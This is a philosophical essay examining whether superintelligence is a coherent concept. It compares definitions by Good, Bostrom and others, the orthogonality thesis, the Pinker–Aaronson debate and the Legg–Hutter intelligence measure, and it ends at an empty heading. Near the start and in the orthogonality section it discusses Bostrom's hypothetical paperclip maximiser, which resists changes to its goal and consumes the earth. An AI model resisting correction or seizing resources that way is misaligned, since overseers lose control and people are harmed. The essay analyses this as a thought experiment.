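# Is superintelligence a coherent concept? How narrow and broad definitions of intelligence change the answer

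## How superintelligence has been defined

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance. Nobody has built one. Writers on the subject usually mean a machine, and their interest is mostly practical, because something that outthinks people might cure their diseases or escape their control.

The standard example comes from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which describes a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It converts first the earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, and it resists anyone who tries to change its goal. To succeed, it would have to outplan all of humanity, but it would do so to make paperclips. It therefore seems both brilliant and stupid, and some critics, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, have concluded that the idea is incoherent.

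Whether a paperclip machine can be called superintelligent without contradiction depends on what "intelligence" means. The machine is enormously intelligent if the word means skill at getting what one wants. If intelligence also includes knowing what is worth wanting, the machine lacks part of it and perhaps shouldn't be called a superintelligence.

### From Good to Bostrom

Most later definitions of superintelligence descend from one by the statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He used this definition to argue that such a machine would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would do it better than any engineer,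 and the better machines it designed would design better ones again. The argument needs the word "all" because a machine that beat people at everything except engineering would not set off an explosion. Good also thought the machine would need great facility with ordinary language, and that people might ask it for fine prose and poetry.

Three decades later, Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He named three fields in particular: social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they are worse than a single person in many fields. One cannot, for instance, hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

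The definition most people now quote is in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) cites it as describing a mind whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom called this definition tentative. It replaces the earlier definition's "best human brains" with "humans", and "smart" with "cognitive performance", which sounds more like something one could test. It also drops the list of fields.

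Dropping the list matters for the paperclip example. A reader of the 1998 definition can fairly ask how a mind with far more general wisdom than any human could devote itself to making paperclips. The 2014 definition does not mention wisdom. Wisdom may still count as one of its "domains of interest", but Bostrom does not say whose interest decides. He seems to have seen no conflict, since his 2003 paper contains both the paperclip example and the older definition, which includes wisdom.

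In every version of his definition, Bostrom left open how a superintelligence works and whether it is conscious. In 1998 he allowed for a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. A machine without consciousness can also satisfy the definition. In the passage that Müller and Cannon quote, Bostrom grants that consciousness might matter greatly for some moral questions, but his concern is with what would bring about a superintelligence and what effects it would then have.

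### The four parts of a definition

Any definition of superintelligence has to specify what it measures, over which domains, compared with whom, and by what margin. Writers who seem to disagree about superintelligence often differ on only one of these points.

Bostrom defines superintelligence by cognitive performance, but money is another possible measure. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions of advanced AI, including OpenAI's, which concerns "most economically valuable work", and one from a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that set the threshold at 100 billion dollars of profit. "Cognitive performance" is itself imprecise. The essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* counts three different conceptions of intelligence in Bostrom's book, and its main complaint is that he says almost nothing about what intelligence is.

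Bostrom's "virtually all" domains allows exceptions that Good's "all" does not. Some exceptions are necessary because, as Yudkowsky points out in *Superintelligent*, no mind can beat a competent human at noughts and crosses, where perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw. He therefore counts a machine as superintelligent if, in every cognitive domain, it is either significantly better than all humans or already as good as anything could be. Bostrom has also used a looser definition. Wilks (2019), in a lecture at Gresham College, quotes him comparing superintelligences with "the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains", a wording that Bostrom concedes is vague. This version restores the comparison with the best minds and replaces "virtually all" with "many".

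Definitions can compare a superintelligence with an average person, the best human in each field, or humanity as a whole, and these standards are far apart. Good's machine surpasses any one man but would not necessarily be better than ten thousand engineers working together, so his explosion might start more slowly than the definition suggests. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that a superintelligence would be much better at research than any human, but only "possibly" better than all humans taken together. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre requires a superintelligence to outperform collective human expertise, and he compares dealing with it to negotiating with a more advanced civilisation.

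The margin is the part that authors most often leave to an adverb: "far", "much", "greatly". *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) replaces the adverb with a formula. It sorts test tasks into families and, for each family, takes the machine's average quality score $q_A$ and the average $q_H$ of a team of experts. It then divides the gap by its standard error:

$$m = \frac{q_A - q_H}{\sigma_\Delta}, \qquad \sigma_\Delta = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the task-by-task gaps}}{\sqrt{\text{number of tasks}}}$$

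The machine clears a family when $m$ reaches a threshold, for example 2, and its "coverage" is the share of families it clears. This is precise, but it measures how sure one can be of a lead and says little about how big the lead is. Suppose the machine is ahead by one point on average and the gaps have a standard deviation of ten points. With 100 tasks, $\sigma_\Delta$ is 1 and so is $m$, and the machine fails. With 400 tasks, $\sigma_\Delta$ drops to 0.5, $m$ rises to 2, and the same one-point lead passes. Bostrom's "greatly" is vaguer, but a one-point lead would hardly satisfy it. (The scale has further conditions for superintelligence, such as continuing self-improvement, which none of the older definitions contain.)

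| Definition | Measure | Domains | Comparison | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Intellectual activities | All | Any man, however clever | "Far" |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Being smart | Practically every field | The best human brains | "Much" |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Cognitive performance | Virtually all domains of interest | Humans | "Greatly" |
| Keep the Future Human, 2025 | Capabilities | All | Collective human expertise | "Far" |
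| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, 2025 | Quality scores on test tasks | All task families in the test | Teams of experts | Statistically significant |

### Narrow AI and AGI

Narrow AI is AI for one task or one family of tasks. The classic example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Bostrom used it in 2003 to show what his definition of superintelligence rules out, since Deep Blue was smart only at chess and, even there, not vastly better than the best humans. Stockfish now plays chess vastly better than any person, but it still can't do anything else.

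Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks, but definitions differ on which humans. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses roughly the median human as its standard. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult and divides that adult's mind into ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Aguirre's "full" AGI must match or exceed top experts at essentially everything, which he says no human does.

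So the same machine can fall into different categories under different definitions. A machine that equals the leading expert in every field but surpasses none of them would far exceed Hendrycks and colleagues' threshold for AGI. Under Aguirre's definitions, it would be full AGI but not superintelligence. Under Bostrom's 2014 definition, it may be a superintelligence if "humans" means ordinary people, but not if it means the best in each field.

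Aguirre doubts that there is any such thing as "human level". People vary enormously in their ability at any given kind of mental work, and a machine's abilities need not rise together as a person's tend to, so it will be far ahead of people in some and behind in others. *From AGI to ASI* similarly argues that because current models are already superhuman in many respects, the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks from the start.

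A well-known scheme by Meredith Morris and colleagues rates AI systems separately on generality and performance. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises its performance levels. A "competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one at the 90th, a "virtuoso" at the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scheme's grid, which classifies Stockfish and the protein-shape predictor AlphaFold as narrow superhuman systems, and artificial superintelligence as a general one. A system reaches the top level even if it outperforms every human only slightly, whereas Bostrom required a large margin.

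Superintelligence is commonly defined as general, but some authors also speak of superintelligence within a single domain. Bostrom mentioned "domain-specific" superintelligences in 2003 but set them aside, and *AI as IA* (2025) distinguishes them from superintelligence "strictly understood", which has to be general.

### Range and content

A definition of intelligence is narrow or broad depending on how many kinds of task or environment it covers, which is also the sense of "narrow" in "narrow AI". A definition that covers only chess is narrow, while one that covers everything a human mind can do is broad.

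A definition can also be narrow or broad in content, that is, in what it counts as part of intelligence. This difference depends on the distinction between final and instrumental goals. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls a goal final if an agent pursues it for its own sake, and instrumental if the agent pursues it only as a means to something else. For the paperclip machine, paperclips are the final goal, and steel, electricity and its own survival are instrumental ones. A definition with narrow content covers only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding effective means to whatever final goals an agent already has. A definition with broad content adds the ability to judge the final goals themselves, and some authors would add wisdom or moral understanding.

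The restriction to final goals is important because an agent with purely instrumental intelligence still reasons about goals. An agent that makes paperclips has to decide whether to get steel or electricity first, and it will drop either goal if it finds a better route. Häggström points out that choosing good instrumental goals is a hallmark of intelligence by any definition. People disagree about whether intelligence also involves asking if a final goal, such as making paperclips, is worth pursuing.

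In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) illustrates the difference between narrow and broad definitions of intelligence with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to anything that happens to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man need not be unintelligent, since he might be excellent at predicting and planning around his strange preference. Under a broader definition of intelligence, one could call him unintelligent.

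Range and content vary independently. The paperclip machine has a broad range, because it can do physics, persuasion and military strategy, but its intelligence is narrow in content, because all of that serves a goal it never evaluates. An intelligence with a narrow range and broad content is harder to picture but possible. An imaginary hospital adviser, for example, could weigh with great insight whether prolonging a patient's life is still the right aim, yet be unable to do anything outside the hospital.

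Range and content are easy to confuse, partly because the word "general" is used for both. In "artificial general intelligence" it refers to range. Müller and Cannon use "general intelligence" for a human-like intelligence that can also reflect on its goals and revise them, and they suspect that the usual argument for existential risk from AI switches between this meaning and instrumental intelligence. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (Rosenbloom, 2023) describes intelligence in layers. The bottom layer is narrow in content and consists of choosing the best actions given one's goals, memories and sensations. The next adds lifelong learning. The top layer, which Rosenbloom calls full-spectrum intelligence, widens range and content at once by adding generality across problems together with feelings, self-awareness and purposes that "truly matter" to the agent.

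### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's 2012 paper uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". With that meaning, he states the orthogonality thesis, which holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". The name compares intelligence and final goals to two axes at right angles, because an agent's position on one does not fix its position on the other.

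Bostrom writes "more or less" because a very simple system may not have the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about which minds are possible. Bostrom says separately that giving a superintelligence a particular goal may be hard in practice, even for someone who knew how to build the rest of it.

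The paperclip maximiser combines extreme intelligence with a goal that no human would choose. In Bostrom's 2012 version, the machine's goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in the region of the universe that it could ever affect. His other examples are machines that count the grains of sand on Boracay or calculate the digits of pi forever. He does not claim that such a machine would be rational in every sense philosophers have given the word. If there are moral facts, it might lack a faculty needed to grasp them and still be extremely good at producing paperclips.

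## What it would mean for the concept to be incoherent

Bostrom's paperclip machine is a consistent idea if, as he thinks, intelligence and final goals are independent. Pinker calls superintelligence incoherent anyway, and his main argument has nothing to do with paperclips. He made it in a debate that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). The debate grew out of emails about GPT-3, a language model from the company OpenAI, and the two men continued it a month later in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*

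In these two exchanges, "incoherent" stood for at least four different complaints. One is that the concept contradicts itself, as "square circle" does. All the points on a circle are equally far from its centre, but the corners of a square are farther from its centre than the midpoints of its sides, so we can know that there are no square circles without searching for one.

Another complaint is that nobody could recognise a superintelligence. If people can't say what a machine would have to do to count as superintelligent, then it has no clear meaning to claim or deny that such a machine exists.

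A concept may also fail to pick out any single property or mechanism. Weeds, for example, have nothing in common except that they grow where a gardener doesn't want them. The word is consistent, anyone can recognise a weed, and gardens are full of them. But no substance makes a plant a weed, so a botanist couldn't breed a plant with a thousand times more of it.

Finally, the concept may be one that nothing physical could satisfy. A perpetual motion machine is easy to describe and would be easy to recognise, but the conservation of energy rules it out. Contradictory concepts can't have physical instances either, but perpetual motion shows that a concept can be physically impossible to satisfy without being contradictory. A concept that names no single property, such as "weed", can still apply to many things.

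### Pinker's argument

Pinker finds most descriptions of AGI either circular or mystical. "Smarter than humans in every way" is circular because it leaves "smarter" unexplained, and the mystical descriptions involve a power to solve any problem whatever. Pinker's essay offers a definition of its own and argues from it roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment.
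2. Whether a strategy is intelligent depends on the goal and the environment. A basketball strategy can be smart for a team that wants to win and stupid for one that wants to lose, or smart under professional rules and stupid under college rules.
3. A goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent, so it has to come from outside the system that pursues it.
4. No physical system can know all the laws of its world down to the last detail.
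5. So there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and there will be no "omnipotent superintelligence", only "better and better gadgets".

Pinker uses "using information" to mean performing computations that embody logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularities. He uses "attaining a goal" as shorthand for pursuing several goals at once, since goals trade off against each other.

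The premise about goals, which Pinker credits to the philosopher David Hume, is close to the orthogonality thesis. Pinker's definition of intelligence is as narrow in content as Bostrom's, so the two agree that a clever machine need not have sensible goals. They disagree about whether a single system could be clever at nearly everything.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises as they stand, because the basketball example is about strategies and the conclusion is about the systems that produce them. Andrew Gauthier, commenting on Aaronson's post, pointed out that the same player can come up with one strategy for professional games and another for college games. Suppose that fast play wins 60 per cent of games under professional rules and 40 per cent under college rules, and that slow play does the reverse. Neither strategy wins most games under both sets of rules, but a coach who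 checks the rules before choosing a strategy wins 60 per cent under both.

The coach must be able to find out which rules apply, because nobody can do well in two environments that look identical but call for opposite actions. Relatedly, the "no free lunch" theorems in computer science show that no learning algorithm is best for every possible problem, so an algorithm does well only by suiting the problems it meets. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use these theorems in an argument much like Pinker's. They think that true generality is unattainable and that humans don't have it either. In their view, people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots, and even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is bad at chess by the standards of a computer.

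Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who co-wrote the paper, had already said on a podcast that general intelligence doesn't exist. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, as quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis grants that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but claims that a brain could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims may well be true, but Bostrom's definition doesn't depend on either, since it concerns domains of interest to people and not every computable task.

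Goldfeder and colleagues give up the word "general" but keep "superhuman". The AI they want researchers to aim for could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't. So they agree with Pinker that intelligence is specialised, but the AI they describe is still close to a superintelligence. It would have to learn each task quickly, but not be good at everything at once. They also expect that a machine built to fold both proteins and laundry would do each job worse than a specialist machine. They may be right, but a superintelligence only has to beat people, just as a chess program could beat Carlsen every time even if it lost every game to Stockfish.

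Pinker's argument works against the mystical version of superintelligence. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, points out that the set of all problems includes the halting problem of deciding, for every possible computer program, whether it will ever stop running. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can do this, so a program that solves every problem is logically impossible. But since Good, the usual definitions have required only that a machine surpass people, and nobody has shown that people can solve the halting problem.

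Majumdar has a further objection, which is that generality means nothing until one says which tasks count and how often each comes up. He writes the generality of an agent $A$ with resources $B$ as its average score on a mix of tasks $\mu$:

$$\mathcal{G}_\mu(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\big[\Pi(\tau, A; B)\big]$$

Here $\tau$ is a task drawn from the mix and $\Pi$ is the agent's score on it. Suppose a machine scores 0.9 on mathematical proofs and 0.3 on plumbing, while a person scores 0.5 on both. If nine tasks in ten are proofs, the machine averages 0.84 and beats the person. If nine in ten are plumbing, it averages 0.36 and loses. Majumdar concludes that a claim of AGI that leaves out the mix, the scoring or the resources is undefined rather than false. The same goes for claims that a machine exceeds humans overall. Bostrom's "domains of interest" leave the mix open, but one can fill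 the gap by specifying the tasks.

### A faster Einstein

Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence and instead gave the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say in a given situation but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. (Einstein took about ten years to get from one to the other, and a thousandth of that is less than four days.) After one year, it would have had all the thoughts Einstein would have had in a thousand years at his peak.

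An AI could work by simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Nobody has the data to do this, but Aaronson's argument requires only that it be possible in principle, which it is if thinking is a kind of computation. He then added simulations of John von Neumann, Srinivasa Ramanujan and Jane Austen, all sped up and able to work with thousands of copies of themselves. They would soon be the leading intellectual force on earth, and he thought this was enough to call them superintelligences. Whether anyone can build them would then be an engineering question rather than a philosophical one.

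Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein did less well in quantum physics, and he proposed a world government to keep mankind from destroying itself. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, another genius, wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear bombing unless it submitted to world government. Brilliance is limited to particular areas, and running it faster does not extend it to others, so in Pinker's view a machine that produced such advice in seconds would not obviously be superintelligent.

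He also doubted that speed would help much even in physics, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. A simple calculation shows what he means. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits (ones and zeros), so suppose that there are about $2^n$ theories that take $n$ bits to write down. If a scientist can check all the 50-bit theories in a lifetime, a thousandfold speed-up lets the same scientist check

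$$1000 \times 2^{50} \approx 2^{10} \times 2^{50} = 2^{60}$$

theories. The search runs a thousand times faster but gets only from 50 bits to 60. If the true theory takes 500 bits, the speed-up makes almost no difference. Scientists succeed, according to Pinker, by looking in the tiny part of the space where true theories are likely to be, and this takes a better mind, not just a faster one.

His last point was that "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold," because experiments take time. Particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials yield data only as fast as physical processes allow, and scientists use the data to guide their search for theories.

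Aaronson called the argument about search a "switcheroo". The calculation above applies to a blind search, but the simulated Einstein would have all of the real Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts, in addition to the speed-up. Aaronson could have imagined a mind with even better shortcuts, but he did not want to assume anything that might be impossible. He conceded that Einstein might not have achieved much more in a thousand years than he did in one lifetime, but thought this was a radical position that needed an argument.

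In the comments, the computer scientist Ernest Davis imagined a scientist from 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution. Sped up a thousandfold, this man would presumably write thousands of mediocre papers and make no breakthroughs, although his IQ may have been as high as Einstein's. Davis granted that a sped-up Einstein would have produced his great papers of 1905 within a day and general relativity within a week, but saw no reason to be confident about how much more he would have produced after that.

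Another commenter, Mateus Araújo, thought that the delay from experiments mattered less than Pinker supposed. By his account, physicists in 1862 already had the theories that special relativity builds on, so a fast Einstein could have found it then, 43 years early. Evidence is sometimes available for decades before anyone sees what it implies. In those cases a faster or better mind would speed up science a great deal, though it could do little to shorten a clinical trial.

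In his replies, Pinker argues that there are limits to what a fast Einstein would achieve, but he doesn't show that such a mind is impossible, let alone contradictory. If thinking is computation, then a mind much better at physics than any human is at least a consistent idea. It still falls short of the usual definitions of superintelligence, because speeding up an Einstein who is naive about politics wouldn't make him less naive. Aaronson adds von Neumann and Austen to cover other fields, but the result is a community of minds, which Bostrom's 1998 definition excluded. And if each field needs a different genius, that fits Pinker's view that intelligence is many mechanisms.

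### Square circles and perpetual motion

The second exchange began when the writer Sarah Constantin asked whether g, the general factor in human test scores, could extend beyond the human range. In his reply, Pinker clarified what he meant by "incoherent". He denied making "a semantic quibble that the word is meaningless". He wrote that one could define "superintelligence", just as one can define "miracle", "perpetual motion machine" or "square circle", and could even recognise a superintelligence if one saw it, but that this would not make it coherent "in the sense of being physically realizable".

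Aaronson objected that Pinker's examples are not alike. He uses "coherent" to mean, roughly, that we could recognise the thing if we saw it. By that test, miracles and perpetual motion machines are coherent but presumably impossible, while a square circle is incoherent. As a sign of superintelligence, he suggested a mind that surpassed von Neumann in understanding and insight by as much as von Neumann surpassed an average person. If Pinker agreed that people could recognise such a mind, he and Aaronson were arguing only about whether one could exist.

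Pinker thought recognisability was a poor test because it is subjective and hypothetical. He compared it to US Supreme Court justice Potter Stewart's remark that he knew pornography when he saw it. By that standard, Pinker could claim to recognise a square circle, since it would have four equal perpendicular sides and all its points would be equally far from the centre. Aaronson partly conceded the point. He said one could call "square circle" a coherent concept that, for reasons of logic, never applies to anything. But if a boss demanded one by tomorrow morning, the employee would still wonder what the boss wanted. Perhaps the boss would accept a circle in the "1-norm", which measures the distance of a point $(x, y)$ from the centre as $|x| + |y|$ instead of $\sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$. The points at distance 1 then form a square standing on its corner.

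Pinker is right about the test. Anyone can list the features of a thing without knowing whether they are compatible, so recognisability can't rule out a contradiction. But two lines of geometry are enough to show that the features of a square circle conflict, and neither man derived any conflict from the idea of a mind that is much better than people at physics, prose and politics. (A different argument, that a brilliant machine with stupid aims contradicts itself, played no part in their debate.)

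Pinker didn't try to derive a contradiction either. When he restated his view, he said that superintelligence is incoherent because it "corresponds to no single actual phenomenon in the world". So although he mentions square circles, his view is that the concept corresponds to no single property and that no actual machine will ever satisfy it, not that it contradicts itself.

The claim about actual machines is also weaker than "physically realizable" suggests. Pinker compared superintelligence to the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners that people predicted in the 1960s, which he says never arrived "not because it's physically impossible" but because they would be very hard to make and of doubtful use. He went further in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation with the physicist Deutsch hosted by the podcaster Joseph Walker. He granted that, with unlimited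 time and computing power, a single universal computer could converse in any language, solve physics problems, drive a car and change a baby. But he objected that specialised machines are much more efficient, and that any machine can gain knowledge only as fast as experiments can be done in the world. These are reasons to doubt that anyone will build a superintelligence, at least soon, but they don't make the concept incoherent, since even the physical impossibility of a perpetual motion machine doesn't make that concept incoherent.

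### Superpowers and computers

Pinker compares the word "intelligence" to "superpower". Anyone can define "superpower", he says, by listing abilities such as flight, superhuman strength and X-ray vision, but it does not follow that a single physiology could produce them all. Steroids make people faster and stronger, but no dose gives them heat vision. Engineers build machines that fly and machines that see X-rays, each with its own technology, and the word "superpower" doesn't help anyone understand how they work. Pinker thinks that "intelligence" similarly lumps together search, pattern-matching and many other mechanisms, and that people then imagine having much more of the mixture.

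Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, makes a similar complaint with a joke from Molière, in which a doctor explains that a sleeping potion works because it contains a "dormitive principle". Saying that someone solves problems because of their intelligence may explain just as little. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) distinguishes two easily confused views: that a system is intelligent because it can achieve a wide range of goals, and that it is intelligent because it has some hidden property that allows it to achieve them.

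Pinker's comparison is a reason to doubt that superintelligence has a hidden underlying property, but most definitions of superintelligence don't mention one. A machine made of a thousand unrelated programs would satisfy Bostrom's 2014 definition if together they greatly outperformed people in nearly every domain. So a superintelligence could exist even if the term, like "superpower" or "weed", groups together things that have no underlying property in common.

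The lack of a single property would matter more for predictions. If intelligence is one property, a machine that gains more of it should get better at everything. But if it is many separate abilities, progress in mathematics gives little reason to expect progress in persuasion, and an AI that learned to design better AIs might still be hopeless at politics. Pinker mainly worries about extrapolating from one ability to others in this way, and his comparison has some force here.

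Aaronson answered with another imaginary figure, a nineteenth-century sceptic who is told that a single device, the general-purpose computer, will play music, keep a calendar, order food, do difficult calculations and let people talk to their friends. The sceptic asks why anyone would bundle such different abilities, as if the same "superpower" would somehow enable them all. His objection sounds sensible, but it was wrong. Aaronson adds that the sceptic would have been right to warn computer designers how hard each task would be, since they had a century of work ahead of them, but wrong to treat that difficulty as a philosophical argument that the device made no sense.

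Deutsch made the same point to Pinker using the example of a washing machine. As he told Walker, manufacturers used to build washing machines with custom circuits that could do nothing else, until general-purpose chips became so cheap that programming one was easier. Pinker replied that nobody should play video games on a washing machine's chip, and that modern games need specialised graphics processors. Deutsch accepted this for the hardware that handles input and output, but thought the underlying computation might still be general.

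The history of computers shows that very different abilities can share an unexpected mechanism, but not that the abilities we call intelligence do. A music player and a calendar run on the same chip, but somebody had to write a separate program for each. Deutsch himself told Pinker that a universal computer lacks the knowledge needed to do any particular task. Pinker could therefore accept everything Deutsch says about chips and still expect every job to need its own program.

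### What driverless cars can settle

Pinker used driving to show how hard even one part of "everything" can be. Driving has a simple goal and seemingly straightforward inputs, and the driver controls only three things. He would have expected AI to overtake human drivers long before 2022, but that point still seemed to him "years if not decades away", despite enormous investment. Aaronson thought the best prototypes, such as Waymo's, were already very nearly as safe as human drivers.

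By November 2026, Waymo was providing more than half a million driverless rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The company's own figures, which cover more than 270 million miles, show 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers have. An independent study by the IIHS, a US road-safety institute, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles (TechSpot, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*). Pinker was right about "years" but wrong about "decades".

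The cars still make mistakes that few human drivers would. On 11 November, California barred them from freeways after three drove into a closed construction zone and another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its freeway rides across the country. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that remote staff help the cars when they run into trouble, so he would call them "highly automated" rather than autonomous. Even so, on the roads where they carry passengers, the cars crash much less often than human drivers do.

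This evidence bears on whether any physical machine could satisfy the concept. Pinker cited driving as a reason to doubt that machines would surpass people at everything. Driving no longer supports that doubt, but it is only one task, and he could choose another. In a 2023 interview with the Harvard Gazette, he predicted that we will "probably always" have devices that exceed humans at some challenges and not at others. Each task that machines take over makes that prediction a little harder to defend, and a machine that took over nearly all of them would refute it.

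Crash statistics can't show whether the concept contradicts itself, because that is a question of logic and a safe car is not a superintelligence. They help people recognise a superintelligence only by showing how to measure superhuman skill at a single task.

They also don't show that intelligence is a single thing. Pinker said in 2022 that progress in driving had come from engineering aimed specifically at driving, and he could call Waymo's car one more gadget. Evidence against him on this point would have to be a single system that does many unrelated tasks, preferably one that gets better at some of them when trained on others. In a 2022 comment on Aaronson's first post, the computer scientist Boaz Barak noted that the same language models were good at both code and ordinary text, and took this to suggest that one system could be useful in many professions.

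## Intelligence as the ability to reach goals

Pinker and Bostrom disagree about superintelligence, but they define intelligence in almost the same way. Pinker calls it the ability to use information to attain a goal, and Bostrom equates it with the "capacity for instrumental reasoning". This definition is narrow because it covers only the ability to find means to a goal, but it applies broadly because an agent can look for means in any field.

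The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks that, since its early days, AI research has treated intelligence as the ability to reach goals. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) defines a machine as more intelligent the more its actions "can be expected to achieve" its objectives. He traces this idea to Aristotle, who wrote that people deliberate about means and take the end for granted. In the seventeenth century, Antoine Arnauld proposed weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability. In the twentieth, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising the expected value of a "utility function", which gives each outcome a score. Russell calls the usual way of building AI, in which people supply the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it, the "standard model".

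The words "can be expected" separate intelligence from luck. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note only by answering "yes", so after a dozen rounds any clever player will be saying "yes" every time. But the man has decided to shoot anyone who says "yes" in round thirteen. The clever player dies, while a player who missed the pattern might answer "no" and survive. One failure therefore does not show that an agent is stupid, and a fair measure has to average over many situations.

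*General purpose intelligence*, an online paper that defends the orthogonality thesis, suggests that "efficiency" would be a better word for this ability because "intelligence" has too many connotations. The paper keeps the usual word but treats a superintelligence as a "superefficient algorithm". Bostrom's example of a superintelligent paperclip maker seems much less paradoxical with this wording, because a superefficient paperclip maker sounds like ordinary factory equipment that is far better at its job.

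### The Legg–Hutter measure

Russell's formula gives no way to compare a machine that is good at chess with one that is good at law. Legg and Hutter wanted to measure any agent's intelligence with a single number. They began by distilling dozens of earlier definitions into an informal one, which defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

In their framework, an agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. In one example, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, winning a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one every time, which is right half the time. If they are biased, the best guess may be none or two, and a good agent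 will work this out after enough rounds. Other environments reward winning at chess or solving a puzzle, so the framework covers many goals even though the agent always seeks reward.

The intelligence of an agent is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\pi$ is the agent, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (upsilon) is its intelligence.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Each $\mu$ is one of these environments.
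- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes $\mu$, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a trillion zeros is long but simple, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. For a typical random string of the same length, the shortest program is about as long as the string itself.

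Legg and Hutter weight simple environments more heavily because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on it too. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10. But the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers, and its next value is 58. People count 10 as the intelligent answer because it follows from a simpler rule, and Legg and Hutter's weighting gives higher scores to agents that also prefer simpler rules. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

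The measure ranks some simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue gets a lot of reward in the chess environment, but that environment has a small weight, and Deep Blue fails nearly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, usually repeats the best one, and acts at random a tenth of the time. The crude program could never beat a chess champion, but it gets a little reward in a huge number of environments, so it scores higher.

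Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Hutter present the formula as a definition and suggest approximating it by testing agents on a large sample of environments.

### AIXI and its twin

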